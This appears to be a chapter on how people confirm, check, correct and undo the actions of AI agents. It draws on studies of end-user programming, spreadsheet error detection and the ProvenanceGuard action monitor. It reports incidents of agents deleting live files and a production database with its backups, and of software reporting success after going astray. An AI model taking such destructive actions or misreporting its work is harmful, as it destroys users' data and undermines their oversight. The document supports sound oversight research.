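The figures in a confirmation should come from the files and the pending command, not from the agent's account of them. In Zhou and colleagues' study of eight people, the most frequent error was a mismatch between the two. For example, one agent reported clicking 4 July when the screenshot showed 9 July. If the action changes after the user approves it, the software should ask again.

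An accurate count in the confirmation prompt might have prevented the accident with the 48,218 live files. The old mirror held only 7,332 files, so a prompt to delete 55,550, including those reached through folder links, would have been hard to approve.

The user also needs a better way to object than a plain "no". Agents usually look for another route after a refusal, so an agent that doesn't know the reason may produce the same result another way. The invoice prompt could offer "move the 195 paid ones instead" and a space to type a correction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar option on Amazon's agent platform, where developers can let a person change an action's details before it runs, as well as simply approve it.

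## Check the result for a misreading

After the agent finishes, the user can still catch a misreading by comparing the result with what they wanted. Designers of programming by demonstration (PBD) systems learned years ago that users often don't make this comparison. *Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) looks back on three such systems to explain why so few people had adopted this kind of tool.

### Scripts that went astray and reported success

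One of the three was SMARTedit, the editor that learned repetitive text edits. Developers later rebuilt it inside a word processor based on OpenOffice, but the feature never reached the public. Users' feedback suggested that poor usability was the main obstacle.

Sheepdog learned from recordings of experts how to repair Windows computers. After several recordings of a laptop's network settings being fixed, it produced a procedure that could apply the right settings from any starting configuration. The procedure was a statistical model that picked each step according to what was on the screen.

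CoScripter recorded a web task, such as a search for a house, as a list of readable steps that users could edit and share. The steps had no formal syntax, so CoScripter had to guess what each one meant. One wrong guess midway usually made the rest of the script go wrong, yet CoScripter still reported success. This confused the users who noticed, but Lau observed that few watched closely enough to notice.

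Lau drew five guidelines from these systems:

| Guideline | Problems that led to it |
|---|---|
| Detect failure and fail gracefully | CoScripter reported success after going astray. SMARTedit stopped predicting anything if the user made a mistake in an example, and the user had to start again. |
| Make the system easy to correct | Sheepdog's users had to record another demonstration and retrain it. SMARTedit's users wanted to edit a step such as "set the font size to 12" directly. |
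| Present a model that users can understand | Administrators could see what a Sheepdog procedure would do only by running it, and they feared it might wipe a client's hard disk. |
| Enable partial automation | Early versions of Sheepdog could fail if an instant message popped up. |
| Consider how valuable the automation seems to users | Some CoScripter users took longer to find the right script than to do the task by hand. |

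The evidence is informal. Lau based the guidelines on user studies and feedback but gave no figures for how often users missed a failed script.

Today's agents follow some of the guidelines much better. They can close an unexpected pop-up, and users can correct them in a sentence. Misreadings are still hard to detect because, unlike CoScripter's false success message, the agent's report can be true. An agent asked to move the old invoices can move those from earlier years and truthfully report that it moved the old ones, even if the user meant the paid ones.

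### Why wrong results look right

Flash Fill succeeded commercially where Lau's systems had not, but its mistakes are easy to miss. John Walkenbach, who wrote textbooks on Excel, expected most of its output to be fine. Mayer and colleagues quote his warning that it could also contain "exceptions that you don't notice unless you examine the results very carefully".

If the agent moves the 180 invoices dated before this year when the user meant the paid ones, 93% of the files in the archive still belong there. The 12 mistakes are also plausible, because an unpaid invoice from last year doesn't look out of place among others from last year. Proofreaders also miss plausible mistakes more often. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), they catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that aren't words, such as "ther", but only about 70% of those that form another word, such as "love" for "live".

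The other 27 mistakes leave no trace, because those paid invoices are still in the folder where they were before the agent started. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), citing work by the psychologist James Reason, notes that people have difficulty recognising omissions. A user who opens the archive to check the agent's work isn't looking in the folder where most of the mistakes are.

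### How many errors people find when they look

Spreadsheet researchers have measured how well people find errors when that is their only job. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, people working alone caught 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet, according to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016). Groups of three caught 83%. The spreadsheet had only about 20 different formulas, but *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that inspecting it took about 45 minutes. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) explains that the groups did better only because they pooled the errors each member had already found alone. In a 1993 study, people found 56% of errors, and experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones.

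These people examined every formula, which spreadsheet developers rarely do, so everyday detection rates are probably lower. The researchers had also planted the errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) points out that it is very hard to plant errors that represent the ones people make.

A misreading ought to be easier to catch than an isolated error in a formula, because it causes many mistakes of the same kind and the user only has to recognise one. If a user opened all 180 archived invoices and had an independent 63% chance of recognising each mistake, the chance of missing all 12 would be

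0.37^12 = 0.0007%

But the chances aren't independent. Someone who checks only whether each invoice looks old will accept all 12 for the same reason.

People can also misjudge a rule that they can read. Trigger-action rules automate homes and online services with instructions such as "if I leave the house, turn off the lights". In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), 153 people read a series of such rules, half of which contained one of ten kinds of bug. Most kinds of bug made it harder for people to predict what a rule would do. A user who reads a rule may therefore still not see how it differs from what they wanted.

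Many people check whether the software worked instead of whether it did what they meant, but code that runs without errors can still do the wrong task. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified scientists' accounts of how they check AI-written code. In 52.8% of the accounts, the scientists ran the code to see whether it worked. They examined its output in 22.5%, read the code in 19.4% and used a test suite in 2.8%.

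*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) observed data analysts checking an AI model's analyses and found that they often relied on quick sanity checks. They also had to understand operations such as sums and averages to verify how the model had grouped and combined the data. A sanity check will catch a negative price, but it probably won't catch a misreading that gives a plausible number, such as a count of the Super Bowls played in New Orleans when the question was how many the city's team had won.

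### People checking a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what people did when an agent's work contained a mistake. The 36 participants, who all knew some Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

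In one task, an agent had to calculate a member's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The table follows the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results.

| How far the participant got | Defects |
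|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Nearly everyone checked something, but many checks were too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases, the participant had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

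People who missed a defect usually didn't suspect it, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those cases. Mayer and colleagues also found only a weak link between confidence and errors. Time was a better indicator than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with agents made no measurable difference.

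An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They didn't check more often in the second round, but more of their checks were relevant. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

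These participants could reopen a written list of requirements at any time. Someone checking for a misreading of "old" has no such list and may not have thought about every case. But a folder of invoices is easier to judge than code, and the silent defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Even in everyday tasks, people in Zhou and colleagues' formative study missed some errors.

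People may miss a warning sign, or notice it and carry on. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use an agent to price aquarium visits. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and used an estimate, which only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Aids that direct attention

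A tool can show users where to look instead of asking them to be more careful. At Oregon State University, Margaret Burnett and colleagues developed a method for spreadsheets called What You See Is What You Test (WYSIWYT). Every cell with an untested formula has a red border. When users see a value they know is right, they tick the cell, and its border turns from red through purple to blue as more of the formula passes a test. *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) reports that people tested spreadsheets more thoroughly and efficiently this way, but that thinking of values to test was still a significant obstacle.

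A "Help Me Test" button could suggest values, and the researchers used it to interest people in a further kind of check. A user can specify a range for a cell, such as 0 to 8 for the hours an employee works on Monday, and the spreadsheet then circles anything outside it in red. People rarely bother to enter such ranges. Wilson, Burnett and colleagues, in *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming* (2003), tried to persuade them with a method called surprise-explain-reward:

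1. Surprise: The spreadsheet displays a range that is probably wrong, such as −1 to 0 hours for Monday. The user knows that nobody works −1 hours and wonders why it is there.
2. Explain: If the user points at the range, a short note explains what it is and suggests correcting it to guard against bad values.
3. Reward: The user changes the range to 0 to 8, and the spreadsheet immediately circles the −1 that is still in the cell.

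The spreadsheet also calculates a range for each formula from the ranges of its inputs. If each of five days has a range of 0 to 8, the weekly total should be between 0 and 40. In the example, the formula counted Tuesday twice, so the calculated range went up to 48. This conflicted with the user's own range for the total, so the spreadsheet marked the conflict with a red circle.

Wilson and colleagues gave 16 business students two faulty spreadsheets without mentioning that they could enter ranges of allowed values. But 15 students entered some, and 95% of their 279 ranges matched those the researchers had devised. Students took over 13 minutes on average to enter a range in the first task, but less than 4 in the second. Of the 54 conflicts that the spreadsheet circled, 30 led to a bug fix, as did 18 of the 39 out-of-range values. Every student had the feature, so the study doesn't show how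 many bugs they would have fixed without it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who received ready-made ranges fixed significantly more bugs than people without them.

The method works because it makes users compare the spreadsheet with something they already know. An agent could do the same by reporting facts likely to surprise a user it has misread. "I archived 180 invoices, 12 of them unpaid" would alert someone who wanted only paid invoices archived, whereas "I archived the old invoices" wouldn't.

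*Co-audit* (2023) describes ColDeco, a more recent aid for checking spreadsheet columns that AI has written. ColDeco breaks the calculation into helper columns, each described in plain language. If a column of initials comes out wrong, the user can open the step that joins the first and middle initials and see whether the mistake is there. Like outlier finding, ColDeco also helps users find rows that need a closer look, which it does by summarising the rows. For the invoices, helper columns could show each file's date, its payment status and when it was last opened, next to the agent's decision.

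*Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents a tool that highlights possible problems in trigger-action rules and lets the user simulate the rules step by step. In an exploratory study with 15 people, the tool helped participants identify and understand problems. But a tool can't always determine what counts as a problem. In a survey of 447 people about tools of this kind, participants didn't necessarily object to the patterns that the tools flag as undesirable.

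An aid can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three types of summary of an agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and several accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. They recognised 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between summaries.

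The researchers then built the list into a fuller display and compared it with the agent's ordinary log. Twelve people each used both to judge answers.

| Measure | Ordinary log | Requirements and assumptions added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in correct judgements was too small to mean much. The rise in misplaced confidence may have come from the green ticks next to completed requirements. The researchers added these by hand from the agent's log, so a requirement got a tick if it was marked as met in the log, whether or not it was. Like CoScripter's success message, the ticks repeated the software's own account of its work.

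### Trace each action back to the request

Software can do some of the checking itself. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, use provenance, meaning the record of where something came from, to test whether an agent's action has a basis in the user's request. Their tool, ProvenanceGuard, examines each action that would change something, before the agent carries it out. It makes three checks:

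1. The tool must suit the task. If the user asks to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
2. Every value that should come from the context must follow from the request or from earlier results. An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30, but $1,700 passes for someone who owes two months' rent at $850.
3. The request must leave only one suitable action. If the user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so neither is safe to assume.

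More formally, if t is the tool and a is the set of values the agent gives it, the third check requires that no other pair (t′, a′) passes the first two. ProvenanceGuard uses a language model to look for alternatives but doesn't show it the agent's proposed action, because the model might simply justify that choice.

She and her colleagues compared this with asking a language model for a single overall judgement. They tested both methods with 11 models on recorded runs from two benchmarks, one with mainly vague requests and the other with workplace tasks.

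| Average across models | Single judgement | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed, vague requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Bad runs missed, workplace tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Good runs interrupted, vague requests | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, workplace tasks | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The 2.1% is impressive, but it measures how well ProvenanceGuard detects guessing. A run on a vague request counted as bad if the agent chose a reading without asking, even if a real user might have been happy with the choice. The 14.5% comes from only 34 runs, so the rate of unnecessary interruptions is uncertain.

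In the invoice example, the first two checks would let the agent move a file from last year, since moving files suits the task and the file's date fits the word "old". The third should stop it, because moving the paid invoices would also fit the request. But ProvenanceGuard takes each step's purpose from the agent's plan. If the plan says "archive invoices dated before this year", each move can look fully justified. The ProvenanceGuard paper acknowledges that a misreading in the plan can get through this way.

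Tracing also helps little when the request leaves out a relevant detail. If the user never mentioned disputed invoices, moving a disputed one from last year traces back to "old invoices" as well as moving any other does. The script that destroyed a developer's live files would also be hard to catch, because deleting the old mirror followed from the request to rebuild it, and the harm came from folder links that weren't in the request. Tracing doesn't apply to free text, such as the body of an e-mail, because the agent is supposed to compose it.

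Checking each action also can't reveal an action that the agent never proposes. There would be no action to trace for the 27 paid invoices left in the folder.

### A short check of the invoices

Suppose a user wants the paid invoices archived, but the agent reports that it has archived the old ones. The user has a few minutes to check.

1. **Decide what the result should look like before opening the archive.** Here, every paid invoice should be in the archive and every unpaid one in the folder. If the accounts list 195 paid invoices and the agent moved 180, something is wrong.
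2. **Check the files that moved against that description.** The user should list them by payment status, which brings the 12 unpaid ones together. Sorting them by date would only show that the agent had followed its own reading consistently.
3. **Check the files that stayed.** Nearly half of the 60 are paid, so five picked at random will almost certainly include one.
4. **Look up a few borderline files.** An unpaid invoice from last year and a paid one from this year are enough to expose this misreading, because both are in the wrong place. A disputed invoice would show whether the agent had missed an exception.
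5. **Check what should not have changed.** The archive and the folder should still hold 240 invoices between them, the folder next door should be as it was, and a link or two in the accounts spreadsheet should still open the right file.

If one file is in the wrong place, the user should find out which rule put it there before moving it back, because the same rule has probably misplaced others.

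## Repair the damage and the reading

Suppose a user asks an agent to archive the old invoices, meaning the paid ones, and the agent archives those dated before this year. To repair the damage, 12 unpaid invoices have to come back from the archive and 27 paid ones still have to go there. The user also has to correct the agent's reading of "old", or it will make the same mistake next time.

Undoing everything repairs only part of the damage. It returns all 180 files to the folder, which corrects the 12 mistaken moves but also reverses the 168 that the user wanted. The user now has 195 files to archive instead of 27, and if they repeat the request, the agent will probably move the same 180 again.

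It is quicker to correct the rule and then have the agent apply it to both places. The agent should bring back only files it moved in this run, because the archive may hold unpaid invoices the user put there on purpose years ago. The agent therefore needs a log of what it moved.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) draws a related distinction between an agent's context (the information it has built up during a task) and the outside world. Software can always roll back the context by cutting off the end, but it can roll back the world only in part. Rolling back the context removes a wrong conclusion together with any record that it was wrong, so the agent may reach it again. When a user of Claude Code rewinds a conversation, the original request reappears in the input box, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user can then change "old" to "paid" before resending it.

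### Four ways to correct a reading

| Correction | With the invoices | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give another example | Drag an unpaid invoice from last year back to the folder | The example may fit several readings |
| Edit the procedure | Change "dated before this year" to "paid" | The user has to find the rule and understand it |
| Mark the faulty part | Mark "dated before this year" as wrong | The agent has to guess what belongs there instead |
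| Say what was wrong | "No, the paid ones" | The agent may misread the correction |

When the user corrects the agent with an example, the choice of file matters. Nobody has opened 8 of the 12 misplaced invoices in the past year. Dragging back one of those 8 rules out both wrong readings, but dragging back one of the other 4 rules out only the reading based on date. The agent might then archive everything that nobody has opened for a year.

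A spoken or written correction is also a short request, and it can be read in more than one way. "No, the paid ones" could mean the paid invoices instead (195 files in the archive), the paid ones as well (207), or only the paid ones among those already moved (168). *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) describes the same problem with payments. If a user says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and then "No 40", the assistant should change the amount and not make a second transfer. The design therefore has the language model state whether the transfer is new each time it calls the payment function.

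*Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) compared two ways for users to correct a generated program, by giving examples and by marking parts of the program. The tool wrote short Scala programs by chaining ready-made operations. After each attempt, users could give another example or mark operations to remove, to keep, or to keep at the start of the program.

One task was to find the most frequent pair of characters in a text. After three examples, the tool proposed a program that used the operation `min` to pick the alphabetically first pair, which happened to be the right answer in all three. A programmer can see that `min` doesn't belong there. With examples alone, they have to rule it out by inventing a text whose most frequent pair comes late in the alphabet, such as "xyzzzy", but with marks they can remove `min` directly.

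Peleg and colleagues proved that examples can't rule out an operation that appears in some program equivalent to the right one. Examples distinguish two programs only if the programs give different results for some input. Adding a pointless step to the right program, such as reversing a list twice, doesn't change the results, so no example can rule out the longer program.

They then divided 32 developers into three groups, who worked on up to three tasks each. The table gives the range of the medians across the tasks.

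| Measure | Examples only | Marks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per round | 71–168 s | 50–61 s | 54–96 s |
| Median number of rounds | 2–4 | 8–15 | 7.5–8 |
| Sessions that ended with a correct program | 28 of 33 (85%) | 18 of 27 (67%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |

Marking was faster per round but took more rounds, and total time didn't differ significantly. People who could do both chose marking about two thirds of the time. They seem to have found marking easier, although it didn't get them to a correct program more often. With only ten or eleven people in each group, the differences in correctness may be due to chance.

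Peleg and colleagues suggest that the marks-only group made more mistakes because they saw each program worked out on just one example. An agent that lets users edit its rule for "old" should therefore show what the new rule does to several files.

The people who had only examples were often annoyed by operations that kept coming back. One complained that the tool "insists on using take(5) no matter what I do". But many of the programs they accepted worked despite a useless step, and someone who never reads the program wouldn't mind. The case for marks is strongest for people who read code, as everyone in this study did.

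### Repairs on the app's own screens

People who don't read code can also point to a mistake if the software shows its interpretation on a familiar app screen. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Repairs of Conversational Breakdowns in Task-Oriented Dialogs*, describe SOVITE, a 2020 addition to the Android assistant SUGILITE. Before acting, SOVITE shows a screenshot of the app it will use and highlights the values it took from the user's command. If someone asked for an iced espresso and "Espresso" is highlighted, they can drag the highlight to "Iced Espresso". If SOVITE has swapped the start and destination of an Uber ride, they can drag one address onto the other.

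When SOVITE gets the whole task wrong, the user can correct it by naming the right app. For example, SOVITE might respond to "Find a place for tonight" with OpenTable, which books restaurants. A user who wanted a hotel can answer "Booking.com", and SOVITE compares that app's description in the app store with the tasks it has already learned. If it has learned to book hotels only through Hilton's app, it offers to book one there.

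Ten people each went through seven scenarios, six of which contained a misunderstanding. They noticed 57 of the 60 errors, fixed all 57, and left the ten error-free scenarios alone. Two of the three missed errors were swapped addresses. One participant saw "home" and "airport" on the screen but didn't check which was which, because the request had seemed too clear to get wrong.

These figures are much better than those for people checking a coding agent's work, but the tasks were easier. Li and colleagues had told participants to look for a misunderstanding, and each screen had only a few values to check. Because of the pandemic, an experimenter operated the phone for the participants, so the researchers didn't measure whether the repairs saved time.

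The study still supports their main design idea, that people should be able to fix an error where they notice it. For example, a user who spots an unpaid invoice in the agent's list of archived files should be able to drag it out without working out how to describe the problem.

SOVITE applies a repair only to the current conversation. Tomorrow, "find a place for tonight" could bring up restaurants again.

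### When one wrong example spoils the rest

Designers of software that does remember corrections have to decide how much weight to give each one, because users make mistakes. SMARTedit treated every correction as right and discarded any reading that contradicted an example, so one mistaken example eliminated the right reading. If no other reading fitted all the examples, the version space was empty and SMARTedit could not predict anything.

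SMARTedit treated moving on to the next step as approval of its guess, so one careless click could empty the version space even if the user had typed nothing wrong. Lau and colleagues report that six computer science students tried the editor, and their main problem with it was that they couldn't undo several steps.

An empty version space at least shows that something is wrong, but a mistaken example can also leave a single wrong reading, with no sign of an error. Suppose a user wants to move the paid invoices. They drag in a few that every reading would move, then mistakenly drag in one of the four files that only the date reading would move. That rules out the other two readings, including the correct one, and the agent becomes certain of the date reading.

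*Program Synthesis from Noisy Tabular Data* (Ramos, 2019) reports that most tools that learn from examples still had no defence against mistakes in those examples. Creswick and Novstrup (2010), in *Error-Tolerant Version Space Algebra*, had already built one for a tool that blacks out parts of images. Users draw a rectangle on one image and then repeat it on an image of another size, which is nearly impossible to do exactly. A one-pixel error could empty an ordinary version space, the set of programs that fit all the examples.

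This version keeps every reading that is within a fixed distance of what the user drew. With a tolerance of 2 pixels, a rectangle 10 pixels wide could stand for any width from 8 to 12. If the next rectangle is 11 pixels wide, it could stand for any width from 9 to 13, so only widths from 9 to 12 fit both.

The tolerant version learns more slowly. In simulations, it needed 13 examples on average, compared with 2 for an ordinary version space given perfect examples. In practice, four or five were usually enough. The ordinary version was hardly a realistic alternative, because rounding errors eliminated every hypothesis in it in more than 90% of the trials, even when the examples were perfect.

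Distance works for pixels, but an invoice can't be nearly paid. Lau and colleagues suggested a remedy that also works for categories: the system makes a contradicted reading less probable instead of deleting it. Suppose the agent gives the date reading 95% and the paid reading 5%, and assumes that one correction in twenty is a slip. The user then drags back an unpaid invoice from last year. The two readings now have weights of

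0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the date, and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for payment

The two readings are now equally likely, so one genuine correction has not been enough to make the agent switch. A second correction raises the probability of the paid reading to 95%. Users could find repeating themselves irritating, and it would be quicker for the agent to ask, "Should I leave just this invoice, or all the unpaid ones?"

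### Corrections that reach too far

An agent can also learn too much from a correction. A user who drags one disputed invoice back to the folder may want the agent to leave alone only that file, every disputed invoice, or everything from that customer. A user who says "No, the paid ones" might be using "old" to mean "paid" just for today's job, for invoices in general, or everywhere. An agent that stored the last interpretation would misread a request to delete old drafts.

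A single remark can turn into a standing preference in the same way. If a user says "leave the March invoices, the auditor is looking at them", the instruction should expire when the auditor finishes. An agent that saves it as "never archive March invoices" could still be following it years later, when the user has forgotten saying it.

A stored correction should include its scope and its reason, as in "When archiving invoices, 'old' means paid" or "Leave the March invoices until the audit is over". If the agent shows the user this sentence before saving it, the user can narrow it. If the agent also stores the date and the original remark, the user can later see where an odd habit came from.

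Deleting a wrong note doesn't repair what the agent has already done because of it. If the agent applied the note in three monthly runs, all three may have put files in the wrong place. The agent can find those files only if it recorded which notes it relied on for each action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' long-term memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback. That count combines three abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The survey describes the last as rarer still.

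Lantern, which Barbara Staudt Lerner described in 1989, customised software for its users without asking for their consent. According to Cypher, it abandoned a customisation if it detected the user undoing the effects, so users didn't have to answer questions or explain what was wrong.

That suits a customisation people see every day and either want or don't, but it would work less well for the invoices. A user who restores 12 files has shown that something was wrong but not what, and an agent following Lantern's rule might stop archiving altogether. If the user hasn't noticed the mistake, the agent would take their silence for approval. The 27 paid invoices would never trigger a correction, because the agent did nothing to them that anyone could undo.

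### Put the files back

Eager saved a copy of a stack before changing it, and coding agents now do much the same with checkpoints. Claude Code saves one at each request, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. But Anthropic says that rewinding undoes only changes made with Claude Code's own file-editing tools. It doesn't reverse shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or most edits by subagents (helper agents that take on part of a job).

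An agent would normally move invoices with a shell command, so rewinding would not bring back any of the 12. It also would not have restored the 48,218 live files that a script deleted. Other coding agents save files in more situations. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reports that Cline also saves the project's files after terminal commands, and that Hermes saves them before commands it recognises as destructive if the user has turned checkpoints on.

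Saving a copy of an agent's work takes little time. *RippleCP* (2026) measured checkpoints that contained an agent's working files and session transcript. Saving a checkpoint took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring one took 9.7 seconds. The compressed checkpoints averaged 14 megabytes. They didn't include running programs, so an agent that had started a server would have to start it again after a restore.

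A copy is useful only if the agent can't destroy it along with the original. When an agent deleted the company PocketOS's data, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live database, and one call erased both without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. William Baude, the law professor, got the syllabus back because Dropbox held copies that the agent had not erased.

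Restoring a copy can cause new damage. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent's tool edit a file, added a later change by someone else, and tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

| Method | Later change in another paragraph | Later change on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Erased the later change | Erased the later change |
| Restore only if nothing has changed since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
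| Merge the versions | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later change | Left the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four test files. A similar problem occurred with a database. Deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as before, but also destroyed a row that someone had added in the meantime. If a user has written a payment date on one of the archived invoices, the agent should move the current version of that file back rather than replace it with Monday's copy.

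Where no copy exists, an agent may be able to compensate with another action. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that do this. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of what the other agents have done. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a job in advance and, if the job fails, carries out these actions in reverse order. The order can matter. If the agent created a folder in the archive and then moved invoices into it, it has to move the invoices out before it deletes the folder, or it would delete them too.

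An agent can't fully undo a sent message once someone has read it. It can delete its own copy or send an apology, but it can't make a customer forget a demand for money they had already paid.

### When undo can replace confirmation

If undo works well enough, an agent can act first and let the user check afterwards. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes GoEX, a 2024 system built on this idea, which combines undo with limits on how much damage an action can do. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of action and suggested a policy for each class.

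| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | Writing back the earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| Irreversible | Not possible | Never act without authorisation | 115 |

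An action counts as restorable only if the earlier state is fully recorded, the user or agent can put it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. Only 31 of the 203 tools that change anything (15%) met this standard, while 115 (57%) were irreversible. The 15% may be too high, because the labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, 67 moved to a less reversible class and only 6 to a more reversible one.

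These figures are consistent with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, because the 57% counts tools an agent could use, and an agent may rarely use the dangerous ones. The same tool can also belong in different classes from one use to the next. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box and reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

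They also estimated how many confirmations undo could replace. Under their policy, the agent would have asked for approval 1,904 times across 1,209 recorded runs without an attack. Letting it save a copy of a private file before adding to it, instead of asking, removed only one of those requests. Hardly any of these runs contained a suitable file change, so an agent that mostly organizes files would benefit far more. But saved copies are unlikely to remove many confirmations for agents that mostly work with other people's systems.

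By Waghmare and Sufi's standard, moving invoices to the user's own archive is restorable as long as the agent keeps its log, but moving them to the shared drive may not be, because a colleague could find and act on them. A delay can make some permanent actions reversible for a while, as Railway's 48-hour delay does for deletions. An agent could similarly put duplicate invoices in a recycle bin and hold its e-mails in an outbox for an hour.

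The user also has to notice the mistake while undo still works. Claude Code deletes its saved files after about 30 days by default, and a user might not discover that the archive is wrong until they do their year-end accounts.
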